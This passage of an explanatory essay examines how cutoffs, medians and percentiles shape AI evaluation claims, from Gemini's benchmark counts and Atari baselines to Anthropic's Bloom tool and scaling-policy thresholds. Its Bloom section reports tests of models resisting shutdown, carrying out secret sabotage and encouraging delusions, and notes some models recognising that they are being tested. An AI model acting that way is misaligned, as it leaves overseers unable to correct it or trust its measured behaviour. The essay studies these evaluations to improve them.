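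The claim also depended on how the model was prompted. *Gemini* (2023), the model's technical report, gives Gemini Ultra's score as 90.04% with a technique that samples 32 chains of reasoning for each question. With the simpler method of showing the model five solved examples, it scored 83.7%, below both the human mark and the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. On its page, Google compared Gemini's 90.0% with that 86.4% and noted that the prompting techniques differed. With the 32-sample technique, GPT-4 scored 87.29%, which reduced Gemini's lead from 3.6 points to 2.75.

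The report's other headline was that Gemini Ultra had achieved the best result so far on 30 of 32 benchmarks. A count like this uses the best rival's score on each benchmark as the cutoff and ignores the size of each lead or deficit. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8%, 7.5 points below GPT-4's 95.3%. That gap was much larger than Gemini's lead on MMLU, but each counted as one benchmark.

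The total also depends on which benchmarks the developer includes. *Gemini* breaks the count down by type, which is to Google's credit:

| Type of benchmark | Best result so far | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text and reasoning | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Images | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Video | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Speech | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| All | 30 of 32 | 94% |

Both failures were in text, the area where competition between language models was strongest. A selective developer could leave out the benchmarks its model loses. If two equally good models each win 16 of 32 benchmarks, either developer could then truthfully report the best result on 16 of 16.

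Claims about Atari video games, a standard test of learning agents in the 2010s, depended even more on the choice of human. Researchers usually converted each game's score into a human-normalised score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}} \times 100\%$$

On Atari games, an agent that scores above 100% has beaten the human baseline. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 did so on all 57 games in the usual set, and its developers called its performance superhuman. But Toromanoff and colleagues had pointed out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) that the usual baseline was a beginner's score. When they put the world records for 58 games through the same formula, the median was about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, a leading agent of the time.

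In a hypothetical game, a random player scores 100, a beginner scores 1,100 and the record holder scores 44,100. An agent that scores 2,100 has a normalised score of 200%, or twice human level, if the beginner is the human baseline, but less than 5% if the record holder is. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued on these grounds that agents were still far from superhuman and that evaluators should use world records as the baseline.

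World records are a high standard because each is the best result from many people who may have practised for years. Someone could use them as the cutoff to make AI look weak, just as a developer could use a beginner's scores to make it look strong. "Better than a beginner on 57 of 57 games" would have been accurate and hard to misread.

Recent claims take the same form, but some have better cutoffs. The Mathematical Olympiad itself set the 2025 gold-medal cutoff, though AI developers still chose which contest to publicise. Anthropic's human cutoffs for kernel speedups depend on how accurately it converts speedups into hours of work. On MLE-bench, beating half the human entrants is much easier than winning a gold medal. In each case, a reader needs to know who the humans were and how much time they had.

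### How strong is the evidence of intent?

A cutoff that favours a conclusion is weak evidence of bad faith. The cancer researchers whom Altman criticised mostly described their search for a cutoff openly and called the result optimal, which suggests that they misunderstood the statistics and weren't trying to hide anything. A round number such as 7 out of 10 may be a tool's default. A cutoff that makes a model look good may also come from an honest judgement about what counts as serious.

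The evidence of manipulation is clearer for hospitals. The spike in recorded deaths is hard to explain without it, and doctors described it. In a survey of nearly 500 emergency doctors, 49% thought their department had actually met the 98% target, but 67% said its reported figures showed that it had. Some wrote that managers revised the figures before submitting them, or that staff moved patients on the computer system while keeping them in the department. The scores from Chicago's schools are good evidence that the pass mark influenced where effort went, but not that results were falsified.

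Outsiders usually have much less evidence about how cutoffs were chosen in AI reports. They see the cutoff a developer published but not the ones it considered, and they rarely have the individual scores needed for a bunching test. The Gemini comparison was selective, but Google disclosed the difference in methods. Goel described how a company could lengthen a model's time horizon by training on particular kinds of task, to warn about the incentive rather than to accuse a company of doing so.

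### Registering the cutoff in advance

Evaluators can guard against suspicion and their own wishful thinking by publishing the cutoff before they run the test. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, argued that the acceptable ways of dividing data are those chosen without looking at it. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, also says that splitting at the median or another percentile fixed beforehand introduces no bias, although it still discards information.

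Besides the cutoff, a useful registration would have to specify the grader and its instructions, the number of conversations, the comparison model or human baseline, and whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts. Otherwise an evaluator could keep the registered cutoff of 7 and change the grader until the result looked better. With all of this fixed, the evaluator has only one cutoff to test, so the P-value needs no correction for searching among alternatives.

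Registration works less well if the evaluator already knows roughly what the scores will be. Developers test models repeatedly during training, so a developer who registers a cutoff the day before the final test may have seen hundreds of similar results. The people who will be judged by a cutoff also sometimes set it, and registration doesn't stop them from choosing a favourable one. American states set their own proficiency marks largely at their discretion, and could have registered in advance any of the rules that Ho and colleagues simulated. In those simulations, giving pupils more years to reach proficiency could more than double the share who counted as on track, and changing the cutoffs could lower the share of failing schools by more than 35 percentage points.

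Registering a cutoff in advance also doesn't stop people from working on the cases near it. The English government announced the four-hour limit years before enforcing it, and school pass marks are public, so neither cutoff was chosen after the fact. Publishing a cutoff early can make the problem worse, because people then know which cases to concentrate on. An evaluator could instead deposit the cutoff with an outside body and reveal it only after the test. That would work once or twice, until developers learned which cutoffs the evaluator tends to use.

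A developer could also register ten tests and announce only the three that went well. Outsiders can detect this only if the register is public and the developer has to report the result of every test in it. Even if a cutoff of 7 is registered in good faith, readers can't tell from the counts above it that a cutoff of 6 reverses the ranking of Models A and B, so the evaluator should still publish the full distribution.

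## What do cutoffs hide in safety evaluations?

A count above a cutoff can hide a grader's mistakes, and a count of zero can hide a true rate of several percent. When a cutoff determines whether a company should strengthen its safeguards, a yes-or-no verdict can hide how uncertain the estimate is.

### How Bloom turns conversations into a rate

Bloom is Anthropic's tool for testing model behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour to test and can add example conversations. An AI model, the evaluator, works out what the behaviour might look like in practice and invents scenarios that could bring it out. The evaluator plays the user, and any software the scenario involves, in a conversation with the model under test. A grader then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains.

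Gupta and colleagues released Bloom in December 2025 with results for 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when acting as a judge. They ran three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, with Claude Opus 4.1 as both evaluator and grader. In Anthropic's published chart, the elicitation rate for encouraging delusions is 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

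Gupta and colleagues explain that the elicitation rate, with its cutoff of 7, is meant to count severe cases. Elsewhere they describe cutoffs as a way to decide whether a behaviour is present at all. These uses differ because a model that flatters users mildly in every conversation always shows the behaviour but may never score a 7. Bloom can also report the average score.

Like any threshold summary, the rate doesn't show how the other scores are spread. According to Bloom's automatic summary of one test of a behaviour called contextual optimism, 24% of conversations scored 7 to 9 and 60% scored 1 to 3. Only 16% fell in the middle of the scale, so the scores formed two clumps, like Model A's.

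The rate also doesn't show whether the same scenarios bring out the behaviour every time. A rate of 20% could mean that one scenario in five always brings it out, or that every scenario does so one time in five. In the first case, a developer can look for a specific weakness to fix. Gupta and colleagues checked this by running each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied a lot.

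Bloom's error bars show the standard deviation of the rate across the three suites, but readers could mistake them for 95% confidence intervals. With only three suites, a 95% interval for the average rate would extend about two and a half times as far on each side. The bars also omit any error that all three suites share, such as a grader that is always too harsh.

### How well the grader agrees with people

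To check the grader, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two graders rank the transcripts, with 1 meaning an identical order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.23. The researchers note that they had refined the grading instructions using the Claude models' mistakes, which probably gave those models an advantage.

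A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate, because a grader can rank transcripts perfectly and still be too harsh. If a grader scored every conversation one point too high, its correlation with the correct scores would be 1, but Model B's elicitation rate would rise from 15% to 50%, as it did with the one-point update in the earlier example.

Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). This check is more relevant because the cutoff separates medium from high. Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most often about the low and high transcripts, and the few large disagreements had no systematic pattern, so the grader is unlikely to confuse a 2 with a 9. But the elicitation rate is most sensitive to confusion between 6s and 7s, and 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours are too few to measure how often that happens.

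The researchers also checked whether graders were consistent by having models score each transcript five times. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly in tests of self-preservation and of unfaithful reasoning. They also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, so there was more noise towards the high end of the scale, where the cutoff is.

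A grader can be consistent without being accurate, since it may misread a transcript the same way five times. Averaging several of GPT-5's scores would reduce random variation but would not correct a mistake it makes every time.

### How grader noise inflates a count of rare cases

Random errors by a grader might seem likely to cancel out, and in a median they often do. They don't cancel out in a count of rare cases. Suppose a model's true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the grader adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of τ. The share of conversations that the grader places at or above a cutoff c is

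$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. In the table, the true scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 7.

| Standard deviation of grader's errors | Share at 7 or above | Expected number in 300 conversations | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect grader) | 0.13% | 0.4 | 4 |
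| 0.5 | 0.36% | 1.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 5.1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.8% | 14.4 | 4 |

When the grader's errors are as large as the real variation between conversations, the measured rate of severe cases (scores of 7 or higher) is about 13 times the true rate. Errors raise and lower scores equally often, but far more conversations lie just below 7 than just above it, so more cross the cutoff upwards than downwards. The conversations that this grader marks as 7 or higher have an average true score of about 5.8, and only about one in twenty of them has a true score of at least 7.

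Noise can also make the relative difference between models look smaller. Suppose another model's true scores average 4.5 instead of 4. A perfect grader would find 4.6 times as many severe cases in that model as in the first (0.62% against 0.13%). With the noisy grader, the rates are 3.9% and 1.7%, so the ratio falls to 2.3.

These figures are only an illustration, because real scores are whole numbers between 1 and 10 and a grader's errors need not follow a bell curve. Noise tends to make safe models look worse. But if most of a model's conversations score above 7, noise moves more scores down past 7 than up past it, which lowers the rate and tends to make a dangerous model look better.

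Evaluators can reduce the inflation with little effort by having people read every conversation that the grader marks as severe, which in this example would be about five in 300. This check would not find severe cases that the grader missed, so evaluators should also read a sample of the conversations just below the cutoff.

### What a count of zero can rule out

None of Model B's 20 conversations scored 9 or higher. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

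$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 conversations, the limit is 13.9%. If Model B produced extreme cases 14% of the time, about one in twenty tests of this size would contain none.

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

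| Conversations, none with the behaviour | Upper limit on the true rate (one-sided 95%) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no cases. Rates that low can matter for a model with millions of users, and the next section covers ways to forecast them from smaller tests. The limit also holds only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only 80%, the limit for 20 conversations rises from 13.9% to about 17%.

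METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how a count of zero can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that the projects could accept without meaningful extra work. METR's original chart gave this result a confidence interval of 0 to 0, which implied that the true rate was exactly zero. By the formula above, a true rate of up to 18% is compatible with the result. METR replaced the chart and acknowledged the error on 13 August 2025, the day after publication.

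Two common methods produce this kind of interval. The textbook formula for the margin of error multiplies 1.96 by the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate, so the margin is zero when the observed rate is zero. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling fifteen zeros always gives fifteen zeros.

METR's count of zero also hid how close the submissions were to being usable. A submission qualified only if it had none of five kinds of problem, such as missing tests or poor documentation, and all 15 had at least three. But METR roughly estimated that a person could fix the average submission in 42 minutes, or 26 minutes if its code had passed the projects' automatic tests. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average.

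Bloom's results also include zeros, with Anthropic's chart showing a rate of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 on both delusions and sabotage. Because the rate is rounded, there could have been one severe case in the 300 conversations. The upper limit on the true rate is about 1.0% if there were no cases and 1.6% if there was one. If none of the three suites had a case, their standard deviation would be zero and Bloom's error bar would disappear, as METR's did.

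These limits assume that the conversations are independent. Bloom can also build a suite from slight variations on a few scenarios, such as 50 conversations based on ten scenarios. If none of 50 independent conversations contains a case, the upper limit is 5.8%. But if a model behaves the same way in every variation of a scenario, the 50 conversations are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the limit is 26%.

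A model may also score zero because it recognises that it is being tested. Gupta and colleagues found that only four of the 16 models repeatedly showed that they recognised this: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. The three Claude models also had rates at or near zero for delusions and sabotage. This doesn't prove that they behaved well because they recognised the test, and Grok 4 recognised it too but had rates of 43% to 70% across the four behaviours. But if a model behaves differently with real users, its rate in the test is a poor guide to its rate in use, however many conversations the evaluators hold.

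### A cutoff that triggers action

Some cutoffs determine what a company should do next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The list includes the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, because faster research could quickly lead to other dangerous capabilities.

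Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to research.
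- It must be plausible that the automation of research is substantially responsible, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because the earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large, since Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff work four times as fast would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.75. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered those ratings very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

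METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

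Whether 1.9 meets a threshold of 2 depends on which number has to reach it.

| Rule for declaring the threshold met | Number compared with 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lower bound must reach 2 | 1.5 | Not met |
| The best estimate must reach 2 | 1.9 | Not met |
| The upper bound must reach 2 | 2.8 | Met |

The earlier figure of 1.7 and the later 1.9 would lead to the same verdict under all three rules if their intervals were similar. The change matters more to someone who wants to know how likely it is that progress has doubled. By a rough calculation, a skewed bell curve with a median of 1.9 and an interval whose upper limit is 2.8 gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

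Even that chance reflects only the statistical uncertainty in METR's estimate. More broadly, METR says it would not be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and if the right baseline were 20% faster, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained period of earlier progress, so the choice of baseline could change the verdict as easily as the choice of bound.

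A single rate also can't distinguish a steeper trend from a sudden jump. The newsletter's author notes that, judging only by Anthropic's public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The author thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. The distinction matters because the policy's test is whether the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration, which is much less likely after a single jump.

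### Who has to prove what

Requiring the lower bound to reach 2 puts the burden of proof on people who think the threshold has been met. Poor data widen the interval and lower its bottom end, so a company could delay its obligations by measuring or sharing less. If the rule uses the upper bound instead, the company has to show that progress has not doubled, which gives it a reason to collect better evidence. However, it may sometimes take expensive precautions unnecessarily.

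Using the best estimate treats acting too late and acting needlessly as equally bad. If acting too late would be four times as harmful, it makes sense to act once the chance that progress has doubled exceeds 20%. By the rough calculation above, that chance was already about 40%.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which bound must reach 2 or how confident the company must be, and Anthropic makes the decision itself. The standard for the cause of the acceleration is clearer and lower, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration easily meets that standard, although METR considers the figure very uncertain.

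The policy is clearer about what developers should show after a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic recommends that they make a "strong argument" that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whether through misuse or by acting on their own. But it makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and public risk reports with outside review.

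The difference in standards explains much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that they had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone can consistently believe that a crossing is plausible and that nobody has demonstrated it. Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded from METR's report and the policy that the crossing had probably already happened.

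In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Such a survey is a weak basis for ruling out a capability, just as 20 clean conversations are for ruling out rare bad behaviour.

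Anthropic's verdict changed in November, but not because a new measurement passed 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's documents. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

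The word "expect" in the policy made this possible. It allows Anthropic to act before the data are conclusive, which is sensible for a safeguard that takes time to build. But it makes the verdict harder to check, because outsiders can't see most of what the expectation is based on. METR's public report lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers speed up. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but defended the decision.

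### Cutoffs without a number

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have no numerical cutoff. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose help the team would otherwise need to make new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

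Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. The policy doesn't say how much help counts as significant, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. A reader told only that a model is above or below the threshold also can't tell by how much. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish the results, such as how much further novices got with the model's help than without it, and the uncertainty in that difference.

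The policy's threshold for sabotage by AI systems sets a lower standard of proof. It applies once it is "plausible" that widely trusted systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. This is close to the upper-bound rule, because doubt about a model's abilities is a reason to take precautions. Anthropic accepts that the argument for safety at that stage can be fairly simple and rely mainly on the limits of what the model can do.

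## What do medians and percentiles show, and what do they miss?

A median describes a typical result, and a few extreme scores can't distort it. For the same reason, it contains no information about how extreme those scores are. High percentiles describe the extremes, but estimating them takes much more data. When a percentile ranks a model against people, it also depends on who is in the comparison group.

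### Why outliers barely move a median

If nine of Model A's 20 scores were replaced with arbitrary numbers, the median would still lie within the range of the 11 genuine scores. A tenth bad score could make the median arbitrarily large. Statisticians call the share of bad data at which a summary can become arbitrary its breakdown point. The median's breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible for a sensible measure of the centre. A single bad score can make the mean arbitrary. The 90th percentile falls in between, since three inflated scores out of 20 could make it arbitrarily large.

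The median's resistance to outliers matters little on a scale from 1 to 10, where one wrong score can change the mean score of 20 conversations by at most 0.45.

The price is lower precision. For a large number n of scores, the variance of the median is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\,n\,f(m)^2}$$

where f(m) is the density of scores at the median. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this comes to 1.57σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for the mean. The median is therefore about 64% as efficient as the mean. This matches the figure for a cutoff at the mean, because both methods use only which side of a point each score is on, and not how far away it is.

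The median can do better or much worse with other distributions. In a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, the median is twice as efficient as the mean. But if scores form two clumps with nothing between them, the median becomes unstable. Suppose a model scores 2 in half of all conversations and 8 in the other half. In a test of 20 conversations, the median will be 2 about 41% of the time, 8 about 41% of the time, and 5 about 18% of the time, although no conversation scores 5.

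### What happens when the scale changes

Converting every score to a new scale leaves the median result in the middle, as long as the conversion keeps the scores in the same order. For any increasing function g,

$$\text{median}(g(x)) = g(\text{median}(x)).$$

If scores are converted to a new scale that keeps their order, the median of the new scores is the old median converted to that scale. With an even number of scores, averaging the middle two can cause a small discrepancy. Percentiles also have this property, but means do not, so a change of scale can reverse a ranking by means.

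Suppose each step on the grader's scale doubles the harm, so a score of 1 means one unit of harm, a score of 2 means two, and a score of 10 means 512.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Which model looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.7 | 5.35 | B |
| Mean harm | 59 | 29.6 | A |
| Median score | 2 | 5.5 | B |
| Median harm | 2 | 24 | B |

Someone who ranks the models by their means has to decide which scale is right. Someone who ranks them by their medians doesn't.

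This is useful in AI evaluation because most benchmark scales are arbitrary. A benchmark's creators choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts, so moving from 30% to 40% may take more or less real improvement than moving from 60% to 70%. Ranking by median doesn't depend on the scale's units, but the size of the gap between two medians does. The gap is 3.5 points on the grader's scale and 22 units on the harm scale.

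The property also requires the same conversion for every score. Human-normalised Atari scores are converted differently for each game, because each game has its own human baseline. Replacing the baseline for some games can change which game is in the middle, and so change the median.

### Results that a median ignores

For pass/fail data, the median acts as a cutoff at 50%. If passes count as 1 and failures as 0, the median is 1 for a model that passes more than half its tasks and 0 for one that passes fewer than half. A model that passes 51% of tasks therefore has the same median as one that passes 99%, but a different median from one that passes 49%. The mean is the better choice for this data because it equals the pass rate.

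A median across tasks can also miss failures on nearly half of them. On a benchmark of 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th highest scores, so an agent could score zero on its 12 lowest-scoring games without changing its median.

The most serious thing a median can miss is rare, severe behaviour. Model A has the better median but the worse tail. Nine of its conversations scored above 2, and its median would still be 2 if all nine had scored 10.

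### Unreliable medians in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers used to compare algorithms largely by their median score across a set of video games. They preferred the median to the mean because one or two games with very high scores could dominate the mean. But they usually trained each algorithm only 3 to 10 times per game, because even five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of processor time.

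Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how reliable these medians are. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the median to see what a team with fewer runs might have reported.

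The medians varied widely. It took about 25 runs to confirm a real improvement of 25%, and about 100 to confirm one of 10%. Even with 100 runs on each side, Agarwal and colleagues could get an apparent difference of 20% when they compared an algorithm with itself.

The medians were also biased, meaning wrong on average and not just in particular cases. Suppose that on each of three games, a run scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The true average is then 1 on every game, and the median of those averages is also 1. A team that runs each game once gets a median of 0 unless at least two of the three runs score 10, which happens 2.8% of the time, so its median is 0.28 on average instead of 1. More runs reduce the bias, but slowly. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the one from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

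### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommended replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of scores and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest of n scores and $x_{(n)}$ the highest, and n is divisible by four,

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}.$$

They pool the runs from all the tasks before discarding any. The result is a compromise between the mean and the median.

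| Summary | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% | 3.7 | 5.35 |
| Interquartile mean | 25% | 84% | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 2 | 5.5 |

Unlike the median, the interquartile mean falls sharply if an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks. It still summarises rare, severe behaviour poorly, because it discards five of the six Model A conversations that scored 7 or higher.

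Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs above every score, with a band showing the uncertainty. This is the cumulative curve turned upside down. They found that the curves of two algorithms often cross when there are many tasks. On the full set of Atari games, for example, IQN seemed to have more runs than Rainbow above any score of at least twice the human baseline, but fewer above any lower score.

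They suggested one measure that uses a cutoff without discarding distances below it. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ, such as human performance:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\gamma - x_i,\,0)$$

A measure that counts all runs above the target the same makes sense if further improvement has little value. On Atari, it ranked some algorithms differently than the median and the interquartile mean did. Newer algorithms had typically improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

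### Which published comparisons changed

When Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to published results, many claimed improvements became doubtful.

| Algorithms and benchmark | Earlier claim | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| OTR and DER, Atari 100k | OTR had the higher median | DER may be better |
| CURL and DER, Atari 100k | CURL was better | DER is better when both use the same scoring procedure |
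| M-IQN and Rainbow, full Atari set | M-IQN had the higher median | The confidence intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 and DQN, full Atari set | C51 was much better | The intervals overlap heavily, using an updated version of DQN |
| Nine algorithms, six simulated control tasks | Nearly all beat at least one earlier algorithm | Most don't consistently rank above those they were said to beat |
| UCB-DrAC and PLR, Procgen games | UCB-DrAC was better | UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of doing better on a random game |

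Only the first two rows suggest that the earlier ranking was the wrong way round. CURL's score was the best it reached during training, while DER's was its score at the end, so the problem with CURL had little to do with medians. In most of the other cases, the reanalysis didn't settle which algorithm was better. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues note that deciding between them requires an interval for the difference.

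Some researchers have since adopted these methods, although the few examples here can't show how common they are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval as its main measure, calculated with rliable, the software that Agarwal and colleagues released. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the interquartile mean because it limits the effect of outliers and keeps more statistical power than the median. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also raised the number of runs per method from three to nine. Outside games, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means and plots the share of runs above each data rate.

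Even with better summary statistics, researchers still have to choose which to report. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, and finds that the apparent best algorithm depends on the metric, the data and how much effort goes into tuning.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

A percentile can also show where a result ranks among people's results, as the leaderboard percentiles on MLE-bench do. In the best-known AI example, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared that score, 298 out of 400, with the scores of several groups of people.

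| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| People who took the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Most people take the exam in July, and many of those who take it in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. In Illinois score charts, the median is about 264 for a February exam and 282 for a July one, so beating 90% of February candidates is much easier than beating 90% of July candidates.

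Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among people who passed, but the paper's table and text put it at the 45th. The paper's other figures support the lower number. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So out of every 100 candidates, about 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score below GPT-4.

These estimates have weaknesses of their own. The February and July figures come from charts for an older Illinois exam that was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam but not identical. The other two rows assume that scores follow a normal distribution. All four rows also accept GPT-4's reported essay score, although its graders had not used the official marking guidelines. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

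The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a natural choice for a claim about law graduates, and people who passed are a better one for a claim about lawyers. February candidates are probably the best choice only for a claim about February candidates.

As on MLE-bench, percentile ranks exaggerate differences where people's scores bunch together. A first-time candidate who raises their score from 290 to 300 overtakes 11% of first-time candidates, while one who goes from 350 to 360 overtakes 2%. Martínez found that better prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved it from the 70th percentile of July candidates to the 95th.

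### When the worst results matter most

If the harm comes from rare, severe outputs, an evaluator needs a summary of the tail. A high percentile shows how severe a chosen share of the worst results are, as in "the worst 1% of conversations score 8 or higher". An exceedance rate shows how often results reach a chosen cutoff, as in "1% of conversations score 8 or higher". The exceedance rate is often the better choice for very rare behaviour, because a 99th percentile can't distinguish a model that does something terrible once in 1,000 conversations from one that never does it.

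High percentiles take a lot of data to estimate. If scores are normally distributed, estimating the 90th percentile as precisely as the mean takes about 2.9 times as many results, and estimating the 99th takes about 14 times as many.

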